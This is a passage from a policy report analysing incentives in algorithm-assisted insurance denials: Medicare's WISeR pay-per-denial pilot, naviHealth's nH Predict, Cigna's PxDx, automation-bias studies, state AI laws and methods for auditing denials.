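|---|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | 20 | $450 | $9,000 |
| Below 60 | 40 | $405 | $16,200 |

The vendor with the poor score earns 80% more. It would need only 23 denials per 100 requests to earn more than a vendor with an excellent score and 20 denials. The quality score affects at most a tenth of the payment, while all of it depends on the number of denials. The quality penalty also stops growing once the score falls to 60, so a vendor that drops from 55 to 10 loses nothing more.

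On paper, this contract is good for Medicare. In the example, Medicare saves $1,800 per denial beyond what it would have saved anyway, pays the vendor $450 and keeps $1,350. It doesn't pay for reviews that find nothing wrong, and the vendor has a strong reason to build software good at finding waste.

But the $1,800 is an estimate. CMS acknowledges that nobody can know what a doctor would have billed if the vendor had approved the request. The formula uses the average price of the refused service as a proxy for money saved. It does not subtract what Medicare spends if a patient who cannot get an injection has surgery or more appointments instead, so the proxy can fail in much the same way as spending did as a proxy for illness.

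The 25% rate is the same for every service, so the reward also grows with the price. At a benchmark of $20,000, a denial would earn the vendor $4,500, although the review might take little extra work. That is sensible if expensive services contain the most waste, but it gives the vendor the most to gain from denying the services patients can least afford without Medicare.

Vendors must publish the clinical criteria they use and suggest alternatives to the services they refuse, but the formula does not reward them for teaching doctors to make better requests. A doctor who learns to send only well-documented requests leaves the vendor with fewer denials to bill for. CMS has tried to protect such doctors with an exemption that began in July 2026. A provider who makes at least 10 requests in an assessment period and has at least 90% of them approved can skip the reviews for a year or more. Vendors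 can lower the 90% threshold but not raise it.

The exemption works much like a firm limit, but the vendor's own decisions determine which doctors reach 90% approval. In the example above, the vendor receives an average of $45 per request on requests from a doctor with exactly 90% approved, so exempting that doctor loses the vendor money unless a review costs more than $45.

### Do the safeguards cancel the incentive?

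The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards that CMS says discourage wrongful denials, but some are much stronger than others.

A licensed clinician has to confirm every denial, so the software cannot refuse care by itself. The clinician's time makes a denial more expensive to issue than an automatic approval, but if that time costs $60, the vendor still gains $390 from a $450 denial. The clinician also works for the vendor, and reviewers may favor a recommendation they have already seen.

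Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician each time. The vendor pays for handling these attempts and can earn only one payment for the same patient and service, which CMS says encourages it to get the first decision right. How well this works depends on how many wrongly refused requests come back. Suppose handling a resubmission costs the vendor $60, and a wrongly refused request always succeeds the second time. If doctors resubmit a share r of those requests, the vendor's average gain from a wrongful denial, compared with approving the request at once, is

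(1 − r) × $450 − r × $60

This is positive unless r is above 88%. If doctors resubmit half, the vendor gains $195 on average. Resubmitting is easier than appealing, so doctors may well do it in most cases, but a small practice with many refusals may not reach 88%. CMS also allows vendors to refuse requests that contain technical errors or too little information, and its conditions for payment do not exclude these refusals. A vendor could earn $450 because an office did not send a missing page.

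If a doctor or patient wins an appeal, CMS withholds the vendor's payment or takes it back. But an appeal has to concern a claim, which exists only after the patient has received the service. A doctor whose request has failed would have to treat the patient anyway, send Medicare a bill that it will refuse, and then contest the refusal. Patients who go without the treatment cannot appeal, which is one reason the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful denials. A vendor that loses an appeal gives up only its payment for that case. Apart from handling costs, it earns the same as if it had approved the request.

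The most powerful safeguards are audits backed by the threat of withheld pay or removal from the pilot, because these can cost a vendor more than it gained. The threat is credible because 66 companies applied to take part, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. But CMS has to detect wrongful denials before it can punish them, and they are harder to prove than late decisions, which a time stamp can show. A clinician has to read the patient's records and compare them with the coverage rules, and another clinician might still disagree.

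### The first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF released in September. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Providers in Ohio wrote that patients were crying in pain while they waited.

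A second release, in October, included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies:

| Vendor and state | CMS's complaint | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases still had no decision letter, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
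| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal had missed an extended deadline; CMS threatened to withhold payments | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems after joining about a month late; said clinical review was unaffected and that it was meeting deadlines as of February 28 |
| Virtix, Washington | March 17: blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None in the release |

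CMS has also required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline for decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. So the agency has used its powers, mostly against delays and missing paperwork. The March letter to Virtix is the only one of the four whose reported complaints concern the denials themselves.

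*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while federal officials maintained that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Hanson describes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks. Before the pilot, patients usually had the procedure itself within about two weeks. Hospitals lose income when procedures don't happen, and a senator who opposes the pilot published the survey, but delays of that length are consistent with CMS's own letters.

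The number of denials is harder to interpret. CMS picked these services because it thought doctors overused them, so a high denial rate could mean that the reviews are working. It could also mean that doctors had not yet learned which documents to send, or that vendors were refusing valid requests. Interpreting the number requires knowing how many of the denials were correct.

The best evidence on what happened to care comes from a JAMA study by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services* gives the results:

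| Service | Overall change relative to other states | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −15% | About −21% | About −9% |
| Other targeted services | About −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Services that CMS had planned to include but did not | No significant change | | |

The last row makes it likely that WISeR caused the drop, since anything else happening in those states should have affected the omitted services too. In the raw figures that Levin-Scherz reproduces, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere, so much of the measured effect is growth that did not happen. A payer worried about overuse would hope for that result. But Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and their figures include patients whose doctors never made a request as well as patients whose requests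 failed.

### Harm from the launch and harm from the contract

Much of the pilot's early trouble came from a hurried launch rather than the payment formula, although critics often cite the delays and the formula together. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and from a vendor. About a month before the start, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A company that cared only about denial payments would not have proposed this, because the vendor earns nothing from approvals, or from a request that sits in a queue for 83 days.

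The contract could still contribute to delays indirectly. Vendors pay for their own reviewers, and a low quality score, which covers timeliness, reduces their payments by at most 10%. A vendor might therefore save more by understaffing than it loses by answering late. The resulting delays could last as long as the contract, unlike those from a rushed launch, which should fade as the software improves.

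Denials need a different test, because a wrongful denial can come from a software fault, a missing document or the vendor's wish to be paid. CMS could have outside clinicians re-review a random sample of each quarter's denials and approvals. If wrongful denials and wrongful approvals were equally common and both became rarer over time, inexperience would be the more likely explanation. If wrongful denials greatly outnumbered wrongful approvals, and were most common for services with high benchmarks, the payment formula would be the most likely cause. The recovery in injections between the first and second quarters is consistent with doctors and vendors learning. The other services recovered much less, which could mean that vendors were stopping real waste or still refusing valid requests.

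CMS pays all six vendors in the pilot under the same formula, so differences between the six states and the rest of the country combine the effect of prior authorization with the effect of paying for denials. If CMS had paid three vendors per denial and three per review, it could have begun to separate the two effects, though with only three states in each group, the estimates would be rough.

### The dispute in Congress

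In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered only whether the notice that launched the WISeR pilot was a rule, which CMS would have had to send to Congress before it took effect. The US health department said the notice was only guidance and left the coverage rules unchanged. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) rejected this argument because the notice in effect moved decisions to companies that work differently and have a different incentive to deny requests. The contractors that normally handle Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, while WISeR's vendors earn money from requests that don't end in a paid claim.

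GAO concluded that this change could affect which claims Medicare pays. It did not find that vendors had wrongly denied care, and it said the pilot's ultimate effects were unclear. Still, the decision shows that a payment contract can change outcomes even when no written coverage rule changes.

The decision also gave Congress a way to repeal the pilot without facing a Senate filibuster. Democrats introduced a resolution on May 20, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. The vote followed party lines, according to Olsen (2026) in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

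Opposition in the House had been broader. Healthcare Dive reported that on June 9 the Appropriations Committee, which has a Republican majority, voted unanimously to defund the pilot. The ban would also cover any other model that brought prior authorization to traditional Medicare, and Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot* quotes wording that extends it to funds from "any other Act". But the spending bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running.

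That law expires on December 11, 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another temporary extension, perhaps into February or March, as the most likely outcome. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader took a first step on December 3 toward combining an extension with the annual defense bill. Opponents could try to attach the WISeR ban to that package. If they fail, they will have another chance after January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the pilot.

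Most of these votes were about whether to keep or end WISeR, but some doctors' groups also proposed changing it. The American Society of Echocardiography joined a letter in November 2025 that asked Congress to delay the pilot, exempt doctors with good records and stop tying vendors' pay to denials (ASE, 2025). The last request deserves more attention than it has had, because a future program could use the same payment formula under another name.

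### A sponsor that wanted more treatment

A contract can also push software toward too much care. Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records to doctors' offices, admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for using its software to influence prescribing. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

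According to the Justice Department, Practice Fusion asked the drug company for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that doctors would see while treating patients. It suggested that extra opioid prescriptions would more than repay the money. In return for such payments, it let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts and the criteria for when doctors saw them. The sponsor's marketing budget paid for the alert, though doctors had good reason to assume that an alert in a medical record reflected medical evidence.

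Unlike Practice Fusion's payments, WISeR's are legal and public, and they come from an agency that is supposed to protect patients. But both contracts pay a company outside the consulting room more when a clinical decision goes a particular way, whether or not that is right for the patient. Checking Practice Fusion's software for hidden cost-cutting would have found nothing wrong, so a buyer should ask which decision earns the vendor more, not just whether the vendor profits from denials.

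### Three ways to pay a reviewer

Suppose 100 hypothetical requests reach a reviewer, and 20 of them fail the coverage rules. A careful vendor denies 18 of those 20 and wrongly denies 2 of the other 80. A strict vendor denies all 20 and also 20 valid requests. A third vendor approves everything. They could work under any of these contracts:

- Pay per denial, as in WISeR, with the figures from the earlier example. No denial is reversed, and the strict vendor has the lowest quality score.
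- Pay per review, at $90 for each request.
- Equal penalties, with a fee of $110 for each request, less $500 for each wrongful denial and $500 for each wrongful approval.

| Vendor | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Pay per denial | Pay per review | Equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 2 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Strict | 20 | 0 | $16,200 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | $0 | $9,000 | $1,000 |

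Paying per denial gives the strict vendor the most money. This is less dangerous when the review happens after treatment. GAO notes that Medicare pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but these auditors review only bills that Medicare has already paid. If they make a mistake, a hospital may lose money, but the patient has already had the care, whereas a mistake in prior authorization may prevent the patient from getting it.

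Paying the vendor per review removes the reward for denying, and Medicare's regular contractors work on a similar basis. But it gives the vendor no financial reason to be accurate. The cheapest way to earn $90 is to decide quickly, and if only denials need a clinician, the cheapest decision is to approve. A payer worried about waste can fairly object that a vendor that approves everything earns as much as a careful one.

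Of the three, only equal penalties pay the careful vendor best. The harm assigned to each kind of error also sets a cutoff, as with sepsis alerts. With equal penalties, denying a request pays the vendor more than approving it only if the request is more than 50% likely to fail the coverage rules. That cutoff may be too low if a wrongful denial leaves someone in pain while a wrongful approval only costs money. Raising the penalty for wrongful denials to $1,500 would move the cutoff to 75%. An even higher penalty would suit some of the services that might be added to WISeR. Cohen reports that a June 2025 planning document mentions cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions.

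This contract is harder to run, because somebody has to find the errors. The table assumes that auditors catch all of them, which would mean reviewing every request twice. CMS could instead check a random tenth of decisions and multiply the penalties by ten. The sample would have to include refused requests that nobody resubmitted or appealed, since errors in those would otherwise go unnoticed. The auditors should not see the vendor's decision before making their own, and their pay should not depend on what they find. Doctors will disagree about some requests, as the four cardiology experts did about Little John Cupp's heart test, so it would be fair to count a decision as an error only when two auditors independently reach the opposite answer.

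A simpler reform would keep WISeR's formula and give the quality score more weight, but the increase would have to be large. Even if the lowest score cut the vendor's payments by half instead of a tenth, the strict vendor would earn $225 for each of its 40 denials, or $9,000 in total, the same as the careful vendor.

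## Keeping human review independent of the score

A clinician has to confirm every WISeR denial. Insurers often respond similarly to criticism of their own software, saying that the tool only provides information and a doctor decides. Whether that protects patients depends on what the doctor can do. If a review is independent of the score, new facts about the patient can change the decision even when the score stays the same.

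For human review to be independent of the score, reviewers need time to read the case and information that the score leaves out, such as the stairs to Judith Sullivan's front door. They also need the authority to reach a different answer without being penalized for it. Each of these is of little use without the others. For example, a doctor who has an hour for each case but sees only the score can do little except repeat it.

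### How naviHealth used nH Predict

Ross and Herman report that naviHealth staff ran nH Predict while the patient was in the hospital and again on arrival at the nursing home. A case manager, also called a care coordinator, entered the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, as well as how much help the patient needed with eating or getting to the toilet and whether they could understand a newspaper. The software then used its database of 6 million past patients to produce a six-page report with a predicted length of stay and a target discharge date.

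Case managers then gathered medical records and timed their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. As the date approached, they either asked for more days or recommended a denial. A physician employed by naviHealth made the final decision.

Two clinicians were therefore supposed to look at each case before payment stopped. But one case manager told Ross and Herman of a caseload of 27 patients, which had recently reached 40. If all 40 needed attention on the same day, each would get 12 minutes. In 2021 case managers complained that physicians had gone against their advice and stopped payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

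A training document gave case managers a response to use if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave. They were to point out that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if a good answer can change the decision, but the company's performance targets gave case managers a reason to prefer that the nurse not have a good answer.

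### What a 1% target does to a prediction

In 2022, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth wanted case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company added up the days for all of a case manager's patients, so the prediction became a limit that those patients shared. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101. If one caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early.

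Even a case manager who made every decision correctly could miss such a target by chance. Suppose the average stay is 17 days, the predictions are right on average, and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 6 days. The average stay for a case manager with 100 patients will then vary by about 6 ÷ √100, or 0.6 days. The case manager would exceed a 3% allowance (0.51 days) about 20% of the time and a 1% allowance (0.17 days) about 39% of the time.

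Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the 1% target, and for filing documents late. She also said a supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing. NaviHealth replied that the target uses company-wide data, is one of several measures and does not apply to the care of any individual patient.

UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, says that medical directors make the decisions to deny coverage and base them on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal". It said in its answers to a lawsuit by patients that there were about 130 of these doctors. The reported target applied to case managers, so it could have affected patients even if UnitedHealth's statement is accurate. A doctor may never see the best argument for a longer stay if the recommendation to deny comes from a case manager who has a reason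 not to ask for more days.

### Denial rates at UnitedHealthcare

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, uses data from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers to show the share of requests for post-acute care they denied.

| Year | UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute facilities | UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | Humana, skilled nursing | CVS, skilled nursing |
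|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's requests grew by 27% over these years, while its denials more than tripled, from about 22,000 to about 74,500. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who checked only that published rate would have missed the increase.

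It is much less clear that nH Predict caused the rise. The figures count refusals to admit patients, but the algorithm was best known for helping decide when to stop paying for people already in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, but one current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

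The date of adoption is also uncertain. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began working for it around July 2019, which makes 2019 a poor "before" year, but the subcommittee treats 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these patients. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly, and CVS had a higher rate than UnitedHealthcare throughout. These comparisons suggest that how UnitedHealthcare reviewed requests mattered more than the algorithm alone.

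UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software, including an automated model that led to faster reviews and more denials, according to minutes from April 2021. The company attributed the additional denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found this troubling, but if the model helped doctors notice relevant evidence, it was working as it should. UnitedHealthcare could have tested its explanation by asking doctors who had not seen the model's output to review the additional denials.

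The HHS OIG review of requests from June 2024 found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for skilled nursing, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients or providers appealed. For more intensive care, Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports naviHealth denial rates of 68% for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term hospitals.

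A reversal rate of 97% suggests that many of the original reviews were poor. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their plans' quality ratings, because a denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the rating. Either explanation gives reason to doubt the first review, since an insurer that was confident in its denials would have less to fear from an independent reviewer.

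Sending a case to a doctor can make a denial more likely. Ross and Herman obtained internal rules under which naviHealth's nurses and therapists could not approve skilled care for most people who already lived in nursing homes. They had to send those requests to physicians, who usually denied them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth said the cases were complex and needed a doctor's expertise, and it relaxed the rules in November 2023. In June 2024, insurers and their contractors together still denied 40% of nursing-home residents' requests, compared with 11% for everyone else.

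Some claims about nH Predict have much better support than others. The allegations below come from *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), which patients' lawyers filed in the Lokken lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

| Claim | What supports it | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% | Finding by Senate staff, from company data | nH Predict did not make admission decisions |
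| NaviHealth set a target of less than 1% above the predicted days | Press report, from internal documents and former employees | It was one of several measures |
| NaviHealth disciplined or fired staff who departed from the prediction | Allegation in the lawsuit; press interviews with former employees | It does not judge staff solely on the prediction |
| The prediction in effect decided coverage | Allegation in the lawsuit | Medical directors decide, and nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" |

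### Cigna's PxDx

The doctors at naviHealth had patients' records. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening a file. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), used a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for each one. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

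In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna disputes this description. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson "categorically" rejected what the company called a mischaracterization. Cigna told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that the reviews never deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, found the explanation hard to accept because Cigna was already paying these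 claims before it introduced the system.

There is a reasonable economic case for a system like PxDx. Former executives said a full review leading to a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna added a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny about 17,800 claims and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per claim. Fully reviewing each claim would have cost more than denying it saved. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team that built PxDx, argued that refusing unneeded care cheaply helps everyone who pays for insurance.

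That argument supports a published payment rule better than it supports a doctor's signature. If Cigna told patients that it does not cover a test for a given diagnosis, they could check the rule before the test and dispute it afterwards. Nick van Terheyden instead received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. The test had found the deficiency his own doctor suspected. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

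### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Even if the targets were removed and doctors had the full record, a recommendation they had already seen would still influence them. Researchers call this automation bias and measure it by giving clinicians wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

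Showing clinicians the reasons for a prediction may not help much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

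Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors given correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

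Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in pathology. They had 28 specialists estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led a specialist to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger. The smaller effect may mean that committing to an answer before seeing the advice protects reviewers somewhat, but the tasks differ too much to compare the studies directly.

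None of these experiments involved insurance reviewers, and the participants had no manager who would question them for disagreeing with the software. The results therefore show how much clinicians defer to the software when they are free to disagree. An insurer that adds a performance target should expect more deference.

### What the rules require

US law on individual assessment is older than these tools. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal court held that nursing-home patients are entitled to a decision about therapy based on their own circumstances and not on rules of thumb. Newer rules apply the same principle to software:

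| Rule | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage coverage rule | January 2024 | Plans must consider the individual's circumstances and follow Medicare's coverage criteria; a qualified clinician must review denials based on medical necessity |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may deny care as medically unnecessary; software may not rely solely on group data |
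| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial based on medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each such denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

In February 2024 guidance on the Medicare Advantage rule, CMS told insurers that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will stay, but that the decision about medical necessity must be based on the individual's circumstances. CMS had already told Ross and Herman that a prediction alone cannot justify ending post-acute care, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. The Senate staff noted that CMS had not explained in the guidance how a company should keep the predicted date from influencing the person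 reassessing the patient.

Nebraska's wording is easy to satisfy, because a doctor who glances at a file and agrees with the software gives the denial a second basis. Arizona's comes closest to requiring an independent decision. But federal law overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so a state law like Arizona's would not have helped Frances Walter. It also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from most state insurance rules.

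The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that July. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so insurers have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

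These rules all concern who makes a denial and on what grounds, but they do not limit how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, ban length-of-stay targets or regulate whether a reviewer may see the score before forming an opinion. The Senate staff recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools, and that their internal review committees write rules to keep those tools from influencing reviewers. CMS had earlier declined to make insurers report which AI tools and people were involved in each decision, because it thought the work would outweigh the benefit.

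### Measuring whether review is real

An insurer already holds most of the data needed to check whether its reviewers judge cases independently of the score. The software records when a reviewer opens a file and when they sign, so the insurer can publish the typical time per denial and the share of denials that took less than, say, two minutes. A reviewer who signs after 1.2 seconds cannot have read the file. A long time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, since they may have left it open over lunch, so the insurer should also check whether each denial cites a fact from the patient's notes that the score did not use.

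The disagreement rate is how often reviewers reject what the software suggests. A low rate could mean that reviewers are deferring to the software or that the software is usually right. To tell which, the insurer can give the same cases to two groups of reviewers and hide the prediction from one. Suppose it picks 200 patients whose predicted discharge date has arrived:

| Reviewers | Stays extended | Disagreement rate |
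|---|---|---|
| See the records and the predicted date | 10 | 5% |
| See only the records | 40 | 20% |

Here the predicted date has shortened at least 30 stays. If both groups had extended about 10 stays, the low disagreement rate would be no cause for concern. A high disagreement rate is not a goal in itself, because reviewers who overrule good predictions at random waste money and treat similar patients differently.

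The insurer should then check whether reviewers are penalized for disagreeing with the prediction. It can compare the ratings, bonuses, retraining and dismissals of reviewers who often disagree with those of colleagues who handle similar patients but rarely do. If those who disagree do worse even when later review proves them right, they don't have real authority to disagree. The check has to include the staff who prepare cases as well as the doctors who sign. At CVS, Senate staff found an email in which a manager appeared to use doctors' denial rates as one sign of whether employees were sending them too many cases, so a doctor's approval could count against the employee who sent the case.

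Outsiders can see almost none of this. CMS expects to require Medicare Advantage plans to report their denials by type of service from 2027, according to KFF, although the figures will take several years to appear. Outsiders could then see a rise in denials like UnitedHealthcare's, but not how long anyone spent on a case or whether the reviewer had seen a predicted date.

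## Auditing a system already in use

An insurer can time its own reviewers and hide the prediction from some of them, but patients and regulators need somebody else to check the results. An audit uses documents, decisions and patients' experiences to work out what a system has in effect been achieving. A regulator, a hospital's safety committee or a team of researchers could carry one out in this order:

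| Step | Data it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the target, cutoff history, vendor contract and staff targets | Every version, with dates | What staff did in practice |
| 2. Compare decisions before and after adoption | All requests and decisions for a year or more on each side, by type of service, for adopters and similar organizations | Whether the additional denials were wrong |
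| 3. Review a random sample of decisions blind to the score | Patients' records as they stood on the day of the decision | Harm to patients; care that doctors never requested |
| 4. Follow patients after a refusal | Later bills, hospital stays, deaths and ability to manage at home | What the care would have done for any one patient |
| 5. Compare groups | Race, income, disability, language and neighborhood | Why the groups differ |
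| 6. Ask patients what they knew and could do | Contact details, and a survey that relatives can answer | Whether the denial was medically right |

### Documents, dates and comparisons

The auditor needs the date of every change to cutoffs and staff targets, because last year's denials may have been made under different ones. For example, naviHealth tightened its length-of-stay target for staff in 2023. An auditor who knew this could check whether stays became shorter that year, although the model hadn't changed. If they did, the target would be a likelier cause than the algorithm. Companies rarely volunteer records of these changes, and some are public only because of leaks and lawsuits.

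A before-and-after comparison also needs organizations that did not adopt the system. Suppose the denial rate rises from 10% to 16% at plans that adopt a tool and from 10% to 13% at similar plans that do not. The tool's estimated effect is an increase of three percentage points, assuming no other change affected only the plans that adopted it.

The auditor should count requests as well as denials, because a count of denials doesn't include services that discouraged doctors no longer request. If requests fall from 1,000 to 700 while denials stay at 100, approved services fall from 900 to 600.

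### Reviewing decisions blind to the score

To estimate how many decisions were wrong, the auditor needs a random sample of all decisions, including approvals and unappealed denials. Two outside clinicians should judge each case separately, without seeing the score, the decision or the insurer's reasons. They should judge it first using only what the insurer had at the time, then again with anything that arrived later, to distinguish bad decisions from those that were wrong only because a document was missing.

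*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, used a design close to this one. It examined 247 prior authorization denials, drawn at random from those that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked every case, and physicians reviewed those that depended on medical necessity. An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met the coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). At that rate, the 15 insurers would have denied about 85,000 requests that met the rules in a year.

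Many of these denials came from criteria that insurers had added to Medicare's. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Other insurers asked for documents that were already in the file.

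The 13% is a share of denials, not of requests. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018, so if that rate held, fewer than one request in 100 met the rules and was still refused. The 13% may be somewhat low because the coding experts had read the insurer's reasons, which could have swayed them. Another reason is that a denial could count as correct without further discussion if one physician judged the care unnecessary, but a finding that the care was necessary needed the agreement of a panel of three.

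Medicare's regular audits do not produce a comparable figure. CMS reviews a sample of denials at the insurers it audits each year, but the HHS Office of Inspector General notes that CMS does not calculate the rate of inappropriate denials.

### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, covers only the denials that patients appeal, but people often treat it as a measure of how many denials were wrong. It is much easier to obtain than the results of a random review. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 80, the overturn rate is 80%, even though the other 900 denials were not reviewed again.

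We assume for now that the 80 denials reversed on appeal were wrong and the 20 the insurer upheld were right. The error rate across all 1,000 denials is then 8% (80 denials) if the 900 unappealed ones were all right, and 98% (980 denials) if they were all wrong. The appeals are consistent with any rate in between.

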